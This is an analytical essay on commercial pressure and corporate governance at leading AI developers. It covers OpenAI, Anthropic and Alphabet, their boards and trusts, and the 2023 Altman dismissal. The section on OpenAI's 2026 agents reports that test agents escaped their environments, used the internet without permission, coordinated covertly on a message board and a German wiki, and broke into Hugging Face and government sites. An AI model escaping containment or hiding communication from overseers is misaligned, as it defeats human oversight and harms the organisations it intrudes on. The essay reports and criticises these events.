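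AI companies have also changed their commercial promises. The legal scholar Abiri (2026) notes in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that OpenAI insisted for two years that advertising was incompatible with trustworthy AI, then announced personalised advertisements in January 2026. This change is linked to revenue much more directly than in Anthropic's case, since selling advertisements has no safety rationale. It was not necessarily an error, but on Harari's account it would become one if OpenAI started to train its models to keep people looking at the advertisements.

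### Late and thin safety reports

Safety reports can fall short even when nobody hides anything. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so those tests can no longer show that the risk is low. Laboratory trials with people give better evidence, but they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A company that releases models every few months will therefore publish evidence that is either thin or out of date, unless it waits for the trials to finish.

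Competition contributes to the problem by making waiting expensive, but the science would be slow even without it. A report published on time can still understate a risk, as the outside evaluator METR said Anthropic's August 2026 report on its models did.

Outside rankings suggest that the weakness is general. *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), an AFP story in Digital Journal, reports that Anthropic came first in a twice-yearly ranking but that the industry as a whole fell short. Such rankings depend heavily on what companies publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, gave Anthropic 50 percent for the tone set by its leaders, because its framework clearly stated the need to manage risks but offered less evidence of what leaders did from day to day. A company can write a good document more easily than it can behave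 well, and an assessor who relies on documents will have trouble telling whether it has done both.

### OpenAI's agents in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some got out of the closed environments they were supposed to work in and reached other organisations' systems. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that these failures happened before any customer had access to the models. OpenAI had relied on users to notice the fault in GPT-4o, but it could not do so here.

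OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using the internet without permission and taking part in an improvised message board for agents. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know that the message board existed or understand what the agents' communication meant. Their team fixed the faults it had found, and testing resumed. Within days, agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

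Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19, more than seven weeks after the first sighting. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on July 20 and disclosed this the next day. Detection had therefore worked at least partly in May, but the news did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests, who acted quickly once they knew.

On July 30, OpenAI disclosed that the same incident had affected accounts on four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). It published a full technical report on August 26, alongside an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) notes that many of the details were new, but Forlini (2026) says in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI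 attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

In September it emerged that OpenAI's agents had also used a German wiki to exchange messages. OpenAI had classed this as misalignment (a model behaving in ways its developers did not intend) rather than as a security incident. It had disclosed the Hugging Face breach within a day of linking it to its agents, because that breach affected security at OpenAI and elsewhere. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that the company conceded its practices for disclosing misalignment "need to expand". When disclosure depends on how a company classifies an event, a wrong classification can keep the public uninformed even if no one lies.

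Government systems were also affected. Görgen's critical commentary *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026) collects press reports on the cases in Australia and the United States. The following dates come from those reports and OpenAI's own account.

| System | When agents reached it | When OpenAI knew | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 10 to 12 | July 20 | Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16 and OpenAI its own role on July 21 |
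| Australia's Medicare portal | June | August | OpenAI notified the government on September 10 |
| Websites of the US Commerce Department and the financial regulator, the SEC | Mid-2026 | It did not notice; the independent lab Transluce found the intrusions | OpenAI confirmed them in late September |

The Australian notice went to a public mailbox, which looks more like disorganisation than concealment. A few days later, OpenAI published a list of incidents alongside its new reporting protocol and left the Australian case off, which is harder to excuse. The company has since apologised.

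The best evidence of commercial pressure comes from a New York Times report that Görgen relays. Months before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI employees warned management that nobody was adequately monitoring the new models during tests. They were told that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. If this is accurate, managers heard about a specific weakness and disregarded it to save time. But this is the employees' account, and a release schedule can reflect ambition or rivalry as well as revenue. Schedule pressure also explains the poor monitoring much better than it explains the late notice to Australia.

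There may be many more cases. MacCarthy and Beier cite a report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their experiments went wrong. That number means little unless we know how many were serious. A company that reviews old test records and finds thousands of trivial failures is correcting itself, and it would be unfortunate if the headline discouraged others from looking.

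### Corrections that cost something

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach was expensive. It locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed training runs for its most advanced models, and committed more computing power to monitoring. It also published facts that outsiders could hardly have discovered, including the sighting in late May. OpenAI was correcting itself under intense scrutiny by then, but an executive who cared only about the company's image would have left out the May sighting.

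Anthropic's delay of November 2026 is a stronger contrary case, because no public disaster forced it. The CyberScoop reporter Derek Johnson (2026) writes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company held back its newest model for six weeks to strengthen safeguards against hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay in January if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim as making sure safety measures keep up with development.

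Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, or about $850 million a week. It still earns revenue from its existing models during the delay, so it loses only the additional sales that a better model would have brought. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10 percent, a six-week delay would cost about $500 million. The 10 percent is a guess, and some customers would buy later, but the sum is large enough to count against the view that AI companies always put revenue ahead of safety.

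Anthropic may also gain from the delay. Amodei announced it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for AI legislation. A company that has already slowed down benefits if the law makes its rivals slow down too. Caution also appeals to business customers. But if we count every cautious act as disguised self-interest, no conduct could disprove the thesis. The more serious limitation is that Anthropic delayed a general release. OpenAI's incidents happened during internal testing, and delaying a release does not make internal testing safer.

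AI companies sometimes make corrections before they are sure of the danger. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse, including filters on what users ask and what the model answers. It says it applied the relevant safeguards even when it could not tell whether a model had crossed the threshold. By its own account the cost was reasonable, so this was only a modest test of its willingness to act on uncertain risks. Anthropic also publishes its own assessments of whether it has met goals it set for itself. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 it completed a goal due in January 2027. The goal was to find more ways around its biological weapons filters than the outside participants in its reward programme.

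### Lévesque's comparison of three companies

These are individual cases, and a critic or an admirer of the industry could pick the ones that suit their view. *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a study by the law professor Lévesque (2026) published by the AI Now Institute, is more systematic. It compares the legal structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with what the companies have done.

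The three companies state similar missions to benefit humanity but have different structures. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a conventional for-profit corporation. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, added a company that capped investors' profits, and recently turned that company into a public benefit corporation. Anthropic combines a public benefit corporation with its Trust. Lévesque concludes that all three resolve tensions between money and mission "in favor of financial interest", which would suggest that structure does not make a large difference.

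She attributes this to the need for capital. Training and running large models costs so much that a company must keep raising money, and investors expect a return. Even with $33.2 billion in revenue, Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026. In *Coming Soon* (2026), a summary of the study, she adds that stock market listings will further weaken the incentive to put mission above profit. But listings also make shareholder activism possible and bring stricter disclosure duties under securities law.

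When companies with different structures act the same way, structure alone probably doesn't determine how they act. The cases above support this more modest claim of hers. Anthropic has the most elaborate structure of the three, but it still gave up its pause pledge, and competition was one of its reasons.

Her stronger claim, that financial interest wins, is harder to establish with three companies. They share a need for money, but they also share a country, a pool of researchers and a belief that powerful AI is coming soon whether or not they build it. Any of these could explain similar behaviour. The comparison includes no developer free of commercial pressure, so we can't see what one would do differently. Alphabet also complicates her explanation because it can pay for AI out of the profits of its other businesses. If it behaves like two companies that depend on outside investors, the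 need to raise capital cannot fully explain the similarity. Competition for customers may matter more.

It would be difficult to judge the effect of OpenAI's changes of structure by comparing its conduct before and after them, because the company also gained hundreds of millions of users, several strong rivals and many new employees over the same years.

A study of known conduct will tend to find more conflicts between money and mission that ended in broken promises than ones that ended in postponed launches, because a broken promise is easy to see and a launch that executives quietly postponed may leave no public trace. Anthropic announced its six-week delay 11 days after the study appeared. One delay doesn't refute a general tendency, but it is hard to reconcile with a claim about "any tensions".

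### Why the cause is hard to prove

The public record contains only the errors that somebody found and disclosed. Suppose two developers each make 100 errors. The first finds and publishes 60 of them, while the second finds 20 and publishes 10. Anyone counting published errors would think the first developer was six times worse, although it is much better at correcting itself. OpenAI's list of incidents is long partly because the company reported some of them itself, and a rival with a clean record may have looked less hard for errors. Former employees could fill some of the gaps, but OpenAI, for one, used to bind departing staff with non-disparagement agreements.

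The known errors have several possible causes. Staff may rush because a product has to earn money or because they want to be first to a scientific result. They may also believe that the world is safer if their company leads, which is roughly the argument in Anthropic's policy. A government laboratory racing a foreign one could make the same argument without selling anything. Some errors may also be simple misjudgements. The team that saw the agents' messages in May may not have realised how much those messages mattered.

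The direction of a company's errors can help distinguish honest mistakes from the effects of commercial pressure. Honest mistakes should sometimes make a company too slow or too cautious, while commercial pressure should push mostly towards speed and silence. Most of the errors in these cases were on the side of speed or silence: OpenAI launched despite its testers' doubts, resumed its tests too soon and told Australia late. This is some evidence of commercial pressure, but it is weaker than it seems because excess caution seldom makes the news. For example, if a company held back a harmless model for three months, its customers would never know what they had missed.

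Better evidence would be dated internal records of what executives knew and what they said about cost when they made a decision. The reported exchange about OpenAI's release schedule comes close, so it is stronger evidence than any number of late reports. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on a forum for effective altruists, suggests that fundraising and competition drive Anthropic's practical decisions more than its formal safeguards do. That fits the revision of the pause pledge but does not fit the six-week delay well, and neither the critic nor the company can settle the question without such records.

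Some remedies work regardless of why a company made an error. A rule that every sighting of an escaped agent be reported to the people in charge of testing would have helped in May 2026 whether the cause was greed, haste or confusion. Motive matters more once executives know about a fault, because those who prefer to keep to the schedule will do so unless somebody else can overrule them.

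## Who can overrule management at the leading AI companies?

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the board that oversees the chief executive, so final authority rests with people who gain when the company earns more. This arrangement does little to correct profitable errors. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to change this. Both are public benefit corporations (PBCs), and in both, a body other than the investors chooses mission directors, whose job is to protect the company's stated purpose. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has kept the ordinary form, although two of its founders together hold a majority of the votes.

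### What the law requires of a PBC

Delaware law requires each company to balance investors' returns, the interests of affected people and a public benefit named in its charter, or founding document. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company had to file before selling shares to the public, describes its public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

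The law does not set how much each interest should count, so a board may decide whether a month of extra testing is worth the lost sales. Under the business judgment rule, judges rarely second-guess such choices at any company, and Delaware's PBC law includes a version of that rule. Directors have done their duty if they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and reached a decision that a person of sound judgment could approve.

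If directors read a worrying test result, question the safety team and vote to launch because they expect the model's filters to hold, a court would almost certainly let that decision stand. The same is true of a vote to wait six months. Owning shares is not in itself a conflict of interest, so a director whose own wealth depends on the launch may vote on it.

Only shareholders can sue a board for balancing badly. They must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Directors owe no balancing duty to the people the company affects. If an escaped AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital may be able to sue for the damage under ordinary liability law, but it cannot sue the board for giving safety too little weight.

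The $2 million threshold for a listed company is low enough for some outsiders to meet. At Anthropic's closing price of $88.91 on November 20, 2026, that bought about 22,500 shares, which a campaign group with a rich donor could afford. The group would still have to show that no sensible director could have made the decision. The threshold at OpenAI was far higher when it became a PBC in October 2025. Its shares were not listed and investors valued it at about $500 billion, so the required 2 percent would have cost about $10 billion.

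PBC law is more useful for protecting directors. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report of a TechCrunch article, explains that the form protects directors from investor lawsuits when the directors put AI safety ahead of shareholder value. PBC directors can hardly use the excuse that the law obliges them to maximise the share price, a mistaken belief that Hart and Zingales describe.

But a director who is free to put safety first can still be voted out for doing so if investors hold the votes. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by Anthropic's outside lawyers, therefore treats the PBC as only a first step and the trust that elects directors as the main innovation. PBC status is also easy to abandon, because in Delaware a board and a majority of the voting shares can turn a PBC back into an ordinary company unless its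 charter requires more.

### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their profits, at 100 times the investment for the first backers. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and used that control in November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. In October 2025, OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation and dropped the cap.

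OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of the public benefit corporation, but it alone can appoint and remove every director, as Stokel-Walker reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). On paper, this gives it more power than Anthropic's trust has, because it can replace the whole board without other shareholders' support.

State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI could restructure only if those of California and Delaware did not object. California's attorney general set out his conditions in a memorandum of understanding. One condition goes well beyond public benefit corporation law by requiring directors to consider only the mission, not investors' returns, when they decide questions of safety or security.

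The memorandum also lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds. This matters because the company writes those thresholds. Unlike the testers who found GPT-4o slightly off, the committee can act on a concern that the rules did not anticipate.

Management normally decides whether to release a model. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a group of staff assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough. The committee does not have to approve each launch, and it will probably not intervene if it hears nothing worrying.

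The committee therefore depends on the second step of correction, passing on the news. Even the OpenAI leaders handling a related incident in July 2026 did not hear about the agents' message board, and a committee further from the work is less likely to hear. Those agents also escaped during testing, so the committee had no release to halt. It could have demanded safer test procedures, but only if someone had told it that the existing ones were failing.

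The Foundation's independence is also weaker than its legal powers, because many of its directors sit on the company's board too and so supervise decisions they took part in. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has made two exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

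Even a director who sat only on the Foundation's board would have some reason to care about profit. If a delay cut OpenAI's value by $10 billion, the Foundation would lose $2.6 billion it could have given to good causes. A conscientious director might conclude that the money would do more good than the delay. The old nonprofit faced a similar temptation, but the Foundation's is larger because its stake has no profit cap.

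Aprill still thinks the 2025 settlement is better than OpenAI's earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly handing out grants. She adds that outsiders cannot easily judge how well the arrangement works, because the law requires little disclosure about OpenAI's governance.

### Who can hold OpenAI to its mission?

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, tried to overrule its management in court. He sued in 2024, arguing that its leaders had betrayed the charitable purpose of his donations. He lost in May 2026, when the jury found that he had brought his claims too late and the judge accepted its finding.

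The verdict was based on timing, so it did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The case still shows how hard private enforcement is, even for Musk, who had more money for lawyers than any other donor and a commercial motive because he owned a rival AI company. It did make internal emails and sworn testimony public, which somewhat helps others judge OpenAI's conduct.

That leaves the two attorneys general as the main outside enforcers. They can go to court if OpenAI breaks its promises, and as elected officials they answer to voters, which fits Harari's picture of institutions that check one another. But they have many other duties, and they learn about a decision inside OpenAI only if somebody reports it. Fortune (2026) also raises the possibility that OpenAI will ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement, and a later attorney general might be more willing to say yes.

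### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. The company has five classes of stock, two of which consist of a single share.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9 percent of the general vote, shared among all Class A holders | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
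| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |

Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that the trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, while the general vote decides the other three seats and almost every other question put to shareholders. The founders hold a majority of that vote through a single Class F share. Anthropic says in its filing that this share carries no claim on profits, so the founders' control does not depend on how much of the company they own. Dario Amodei reportedly owned about 2 percent in August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026).

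Public shareholders have almost no say. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Anthropic's trust is unusual, but founder control of this kind is common. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares.

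The arrangement protects Anthropic against the kind of takeover that Hart and Zingales describe. A bidder could buy every Class A share and still lose each general vote by 0.2 percentage points. The arrangement also protects management, because the founders whose votes decide the outcome include the chief executive and the president.

The founders lose their majority once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days. Before then, if most of them can't agree on how to vote, their votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. They can give away nearly all of their other stock without losing control, and each has pledged to give away 80 percent.

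Public shareholders will slowly gain some influence once the founders' share disappears. Directors will then serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Investors therefore could not replace all of the directors they elect at a single meeting, and the trust would still choose the majority.

### How firm is the trust's majority?

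Anthropic's trust chooses four of the company's seven directors, which should let them outvote the others and dismiss the chief executive. But one of the four seats fell vacant in May 2026 and was still empty in late October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), explains that under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. By leaving the seat empty for months, the trustees gave up their directors' power to outvote management.

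The doubt would remain even with a full board, because one of the four seats comes with a condition. The board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for this "designated" seat. It can also reject the trust's decision to remove that director if the trust doesn't allege misconduct. 凤凰网 reports that employees then vote on the question. The trust therefore fully controls three seats, the founders control three, and employees may decide who fills the seventh.

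Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors for that job, but it exempts companies where one holder controls a majority of the board, as the trust does at Anthropic. The trust's control is supposed to keep management in check, but it also allows a senior manager to sit on the committee that can challenge the trust's choice.

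Employees could be good judges of a safety dispute because they know more about the models than any outsider. But many of them own shares, so a director who wants to slow the company down would be asking them to vote against their own financial interest. OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in 2023.

The trustees own no Anthropic stock directly. Four of the five positions were filled at the listing, by Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying the nominating committee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trustees a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

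Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this could preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence, and called the selection "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Harari argues against relying on character, but the trust relies on it heavily because the trustees pick their own successors. Neither public investors nor the public can vote a trustee out.

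### What the trust can and cannot stop

Reports differ on how directly the trust can intervene. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can stop company decisions. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. Both accounts can be true if the trust acts through its directors. Before the listing, Anthropic's charter also required it to notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, which would have given those directors time to object.

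It is less clear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Frazier had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus that gives the board this decision. In October, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell, who both hold seats that the trust fills. A board can normally overrule its chief executive on anything, so these directors could force a vote. But OpenAI's committee has explicit written power to halt a release, and such a rule strengthens the position of a director who wants to stop one.

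Amazon and Google, both suppliers to Anthropic, held 14.6 percent and 13.4 percent of its stock after the listing, all without general votes. They and other suppliers also have influence through their contracts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Such a target could make delaying a launch more expensive, regardless of the directors' views on the delay.

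Zinner cautions that suppliers' contractual rights do not prove that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The listing has made the company less dependent on its suppliers for now. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, against $70.7 billion of commitments, mostly for computing, that fall due in the year from September 30. But its total commitments are roughly $900 billion, so it will need much more money from customers or investors.

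### Who can amend or end the trust?

The trust could lose its power if somebody changed its terms. Anthropic's lawyers explained in 2023 that a large enough majority of stockholders could do this without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would grow as the trust gained seats on the board. They said the trust was an experiment and might need correcting. This is a fair argument from Harari's point of view, since he criticises institutions that make their own rules unchangeable. However, the investors who could change the trust were the same people it was meant to restrain.

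AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked. In June 2026, Fortune reported a similar view from Harvard law professor Jesse Fried, who said a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust and remove the directors it had chosen.

The listing changed who holds the votes, and commentators describe the result differently. Lichtenberg says the trust's share has no expiration date. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker writes that changing the structure requires substantial agreement among several parties. These statements could all be true because they are about different things. An amendment can remove the share's powers without the share expiring, and a vote that overrules the trust on one director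 leaves the trust in place.

Anthropic says in the filing that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors". The exception for the designated seat is one reason for the word "generally". Anthropic also provides for the possibility that the Class T share disappears or passes to someone with no commitment to the mission, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change" (as quoted by KSL). Directors would then still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, but those rest on PBC law, which gives directors wide discretion.

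Two documents govern Anthropic's trust, and only one, the company's charter, was public before the filing. As loops read the charter in early October, the trust's share could become ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholders agreed, so shareholders could not abolish the trust's rights through the charter alone. Any power to act without the trustees had to come from the other document, the trust agreement. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished at the time, might have limited whom the trustees could appoint.

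Without seeing the trust agreement, an outsider could not check the size of the majority required, which shares counted towards it or how long the trustees would have to respond. Which shares count matters most now. If ending the trust takes 75 percent of all votes and the founders' votes count, outside investors could not reach that threshold alone, because all the Class A shares together carry only 49.9 percent. The founders could reach it with the support of about half of the Class A votes.

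In that case the founders would protect the trust from investors, but they would also be the people best placed to end it, even though it exists partly to check them. If the founders' share did not count, the danger would come from investors instead, as Fried warned. The 75 percent figure is invented, but the choice between these two dangers arises at any threshold above half.

A supermajority is hard to assemble, and an open attack on the trust would embarrass a company that advertises its concern for safety. The power to abolish the trust might matter even if nobody uses it, because trustees may avoid provoking those who hold it. The 2023 agreement also let the company, and groups of stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough, go to court to enforce the trust's terms, but it did not give that right to the public, whom the trust is meant to benefit.

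### Alphabet, Meta and xAI

Alphabet has no mission directors and no duty to balance a public benefit against returns. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control a little over half of all votes because their shares carry ten votes each. They gave up their management jobs in 2019 but remain on the board. If they agree, they can replace the directors, who can replace the chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

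Page and Brin's control of Alphabet makes it nearly as safe from hostile bidders as Anthropic. Its directors can spend heavily on safety because the business judgment rule protects them too. But if Page and Brin preferred a faster launch, nobody inside the company could overrule them on behalf of the public. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure after Google bought their company, and Google ended the talks in 2021.

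Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chairman and chief executive and controls about 61 percent of the votes, so the board can dismiss him only with his consent. Elon Musk's xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 but had given up that status by May 2024, which shows how little the status guarantees. SpaceX, which Musk controls, bought xAI in February 2026.

The law professors Fan and Nguyen, who compared governance at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, propose that corporate law should require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on their boards. This would prevent a company from abolishing its committee. The rule would be less effective at a company whose founder elects the directors, because the founder would also decide who sat on the committee. To restrain such a founder, the law would need to specify who appoints the committee's members, give them the power to stop a release, and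 prevent the founder from taking that power away.

The table shows who holds the main powers at the three largest developers. "Safety rules" means each company's published framework for testing and releasing models.

| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the chief executive | The company's board, which the Foundation can replace at any time | The board; the trust elects four of its seven members, but employees may decide one of those seats | The board, which Page and Brin can replace if they vote together |
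| Stop a release | The chief executive or his delegate; the Foundation's safety committee can overrule a decision to launch | Management, subject to the board; no explicit rule in the prospectus gives the board the final say | Management, subject to the board |
| Change the safety rules | Management; the Foundation's safety committee can require changes | The board, after consulting the trust | Management, subject to the board |
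| Change who holds these powers | The Foundation and the company, within their agreement with California's attorney general | The founders have a majority of the general vote; changes to the trust also depend on the charter and the trust agreement | The board and shareholders, among whom Page and Brin have a majority |

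## What happens when mission directors clash with investors?

OpenAI's mission directors have dismissed their chief executive once, in November 2023. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

At the time, Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion to OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary and owned 49 percent of it, but had no seat on the nonprofit board that controlled it. The subsidiary had warned investors that its mission took precedence over profit, and that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

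The board had six members: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the chairman; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. At noon on Friday, November 17, Altman joined a video call with everyone except Brockman and learned that he had been fired and removed from the board. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the board's work, but it gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned in protest.

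In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) use press reports to reconstruct what happened after OpenAI's board fired Altman. Microsoft learned of the firing only minutes before the public did. It promised publicly to keep working with OpenAI but privately pressed the board to reinstate Altman, as did Thrive Capital and other investors. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. One of them replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

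On Sunday, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that removing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft then announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. On Monday, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The signers included Murati and Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman and now said publicly that he regretted doing so.

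Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to resign credible. Resigning usually means risking one's income, but these employees could expect to do similar work, with the same colleagues, for a richer employer. Altman later wrote that Microsoft's leaders had been "ready to welcome all of us".

The directors gave way on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, though he did not regain his board seat until March 2024. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor joined as chair, along with the economist Larry Summers. Microsoft gained a nonvoting observer. In a message OpenAI published, Altman told staff that the company had not lost a single employee or customer.

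### Trust or safety?

Taylor and Summers chose the law firm WilmerHale to review the episode. Its lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published, they concluded that the old board had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They found that the board had the right to dismiss him, but that his conduct did not require it to. They also found that the board had acted hastily, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond.

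WilmerHale had better access than any outside commentator, but it worked for the directors who had replaced the old board. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) notes that OpenAI released only a summary of the findings, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers distinguished a loss of trust from safety concerns.

Testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that concerns about Altman's honesty overlapped with concerns about the board's oversight. CBS News reported that Toner and McCauley both gave evidence about his dismissal. McCauley described a "toxic culture" in which other people at OpenAI copied Altman's dishonesty, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She also said doubts were growing about whether the nonprofit board had any meaningful oversight of the business, just as the stakes for AI safety were about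 to rise.

Murati, who had worked under Altman, testified that he would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). For example, she said Altman once wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, *OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff About Sam Altman*, 2026).

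McCauley lost her seat and Murati now runs a competing company, so neither is a neutral witness. But if they are right, the directors could not rely on what the chief executive told them, and so had no good way of finding out whether a model was dangerous. The loss of trust could therefore be a safety problem even if, as WilmerHale found, no specific safety concern prompted the decision.

Murati's testimony also makes the staff letter harder to interpret. She signed it even though, by her later account, Altman had deceived her. Some of her colleagues may have shared the board's complaint too, but thought dismissing him would do more damage.

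### Too little or too much

Most critics expect mission directors to do too little. The company has to please its investors, partners, founders and staff, while nobody rewards a director for protecting humanity. The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita wrote after the crisis that even creative structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive". OpenAI's later history partly supports his view. SoftBank made new funding conditional on OpenAI removing its cap on investors' profits, and OpenAI removed the cap in 2025.

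Fried and Reiter accept this critique but add that mission directors may also do too much. They use the term "self-appointed mission guardians" for people who choose their own successors and can override investors. As far as they can tell, only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have given such guardians power to pursue missions that conflict sharply with profit.

Fried and Reiter do not count harming investors as failure, because a mission director may have to do so. In their analysis, the arrangement fails when the directors harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what the directors wanted, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". They think this happened at OpenAI. The directors came close to destroying the investors' stake, yet Altman stayed and most of the directors left. Murati and Sutskever, whom press reports described as among the more safety-minded researchers,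 eventually founded rival companies.

### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Fried and Reiter's other example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded it in 1978 and built its brand around progressive causes. When buying the company in 2000, the consumer goods company Unilever agreed to an independent board that would protect the social mission and the brand. Nine of the eleven directors chose their own successors. Unilever appointed the other two, including the chief executive, and kept control of finances and operations.

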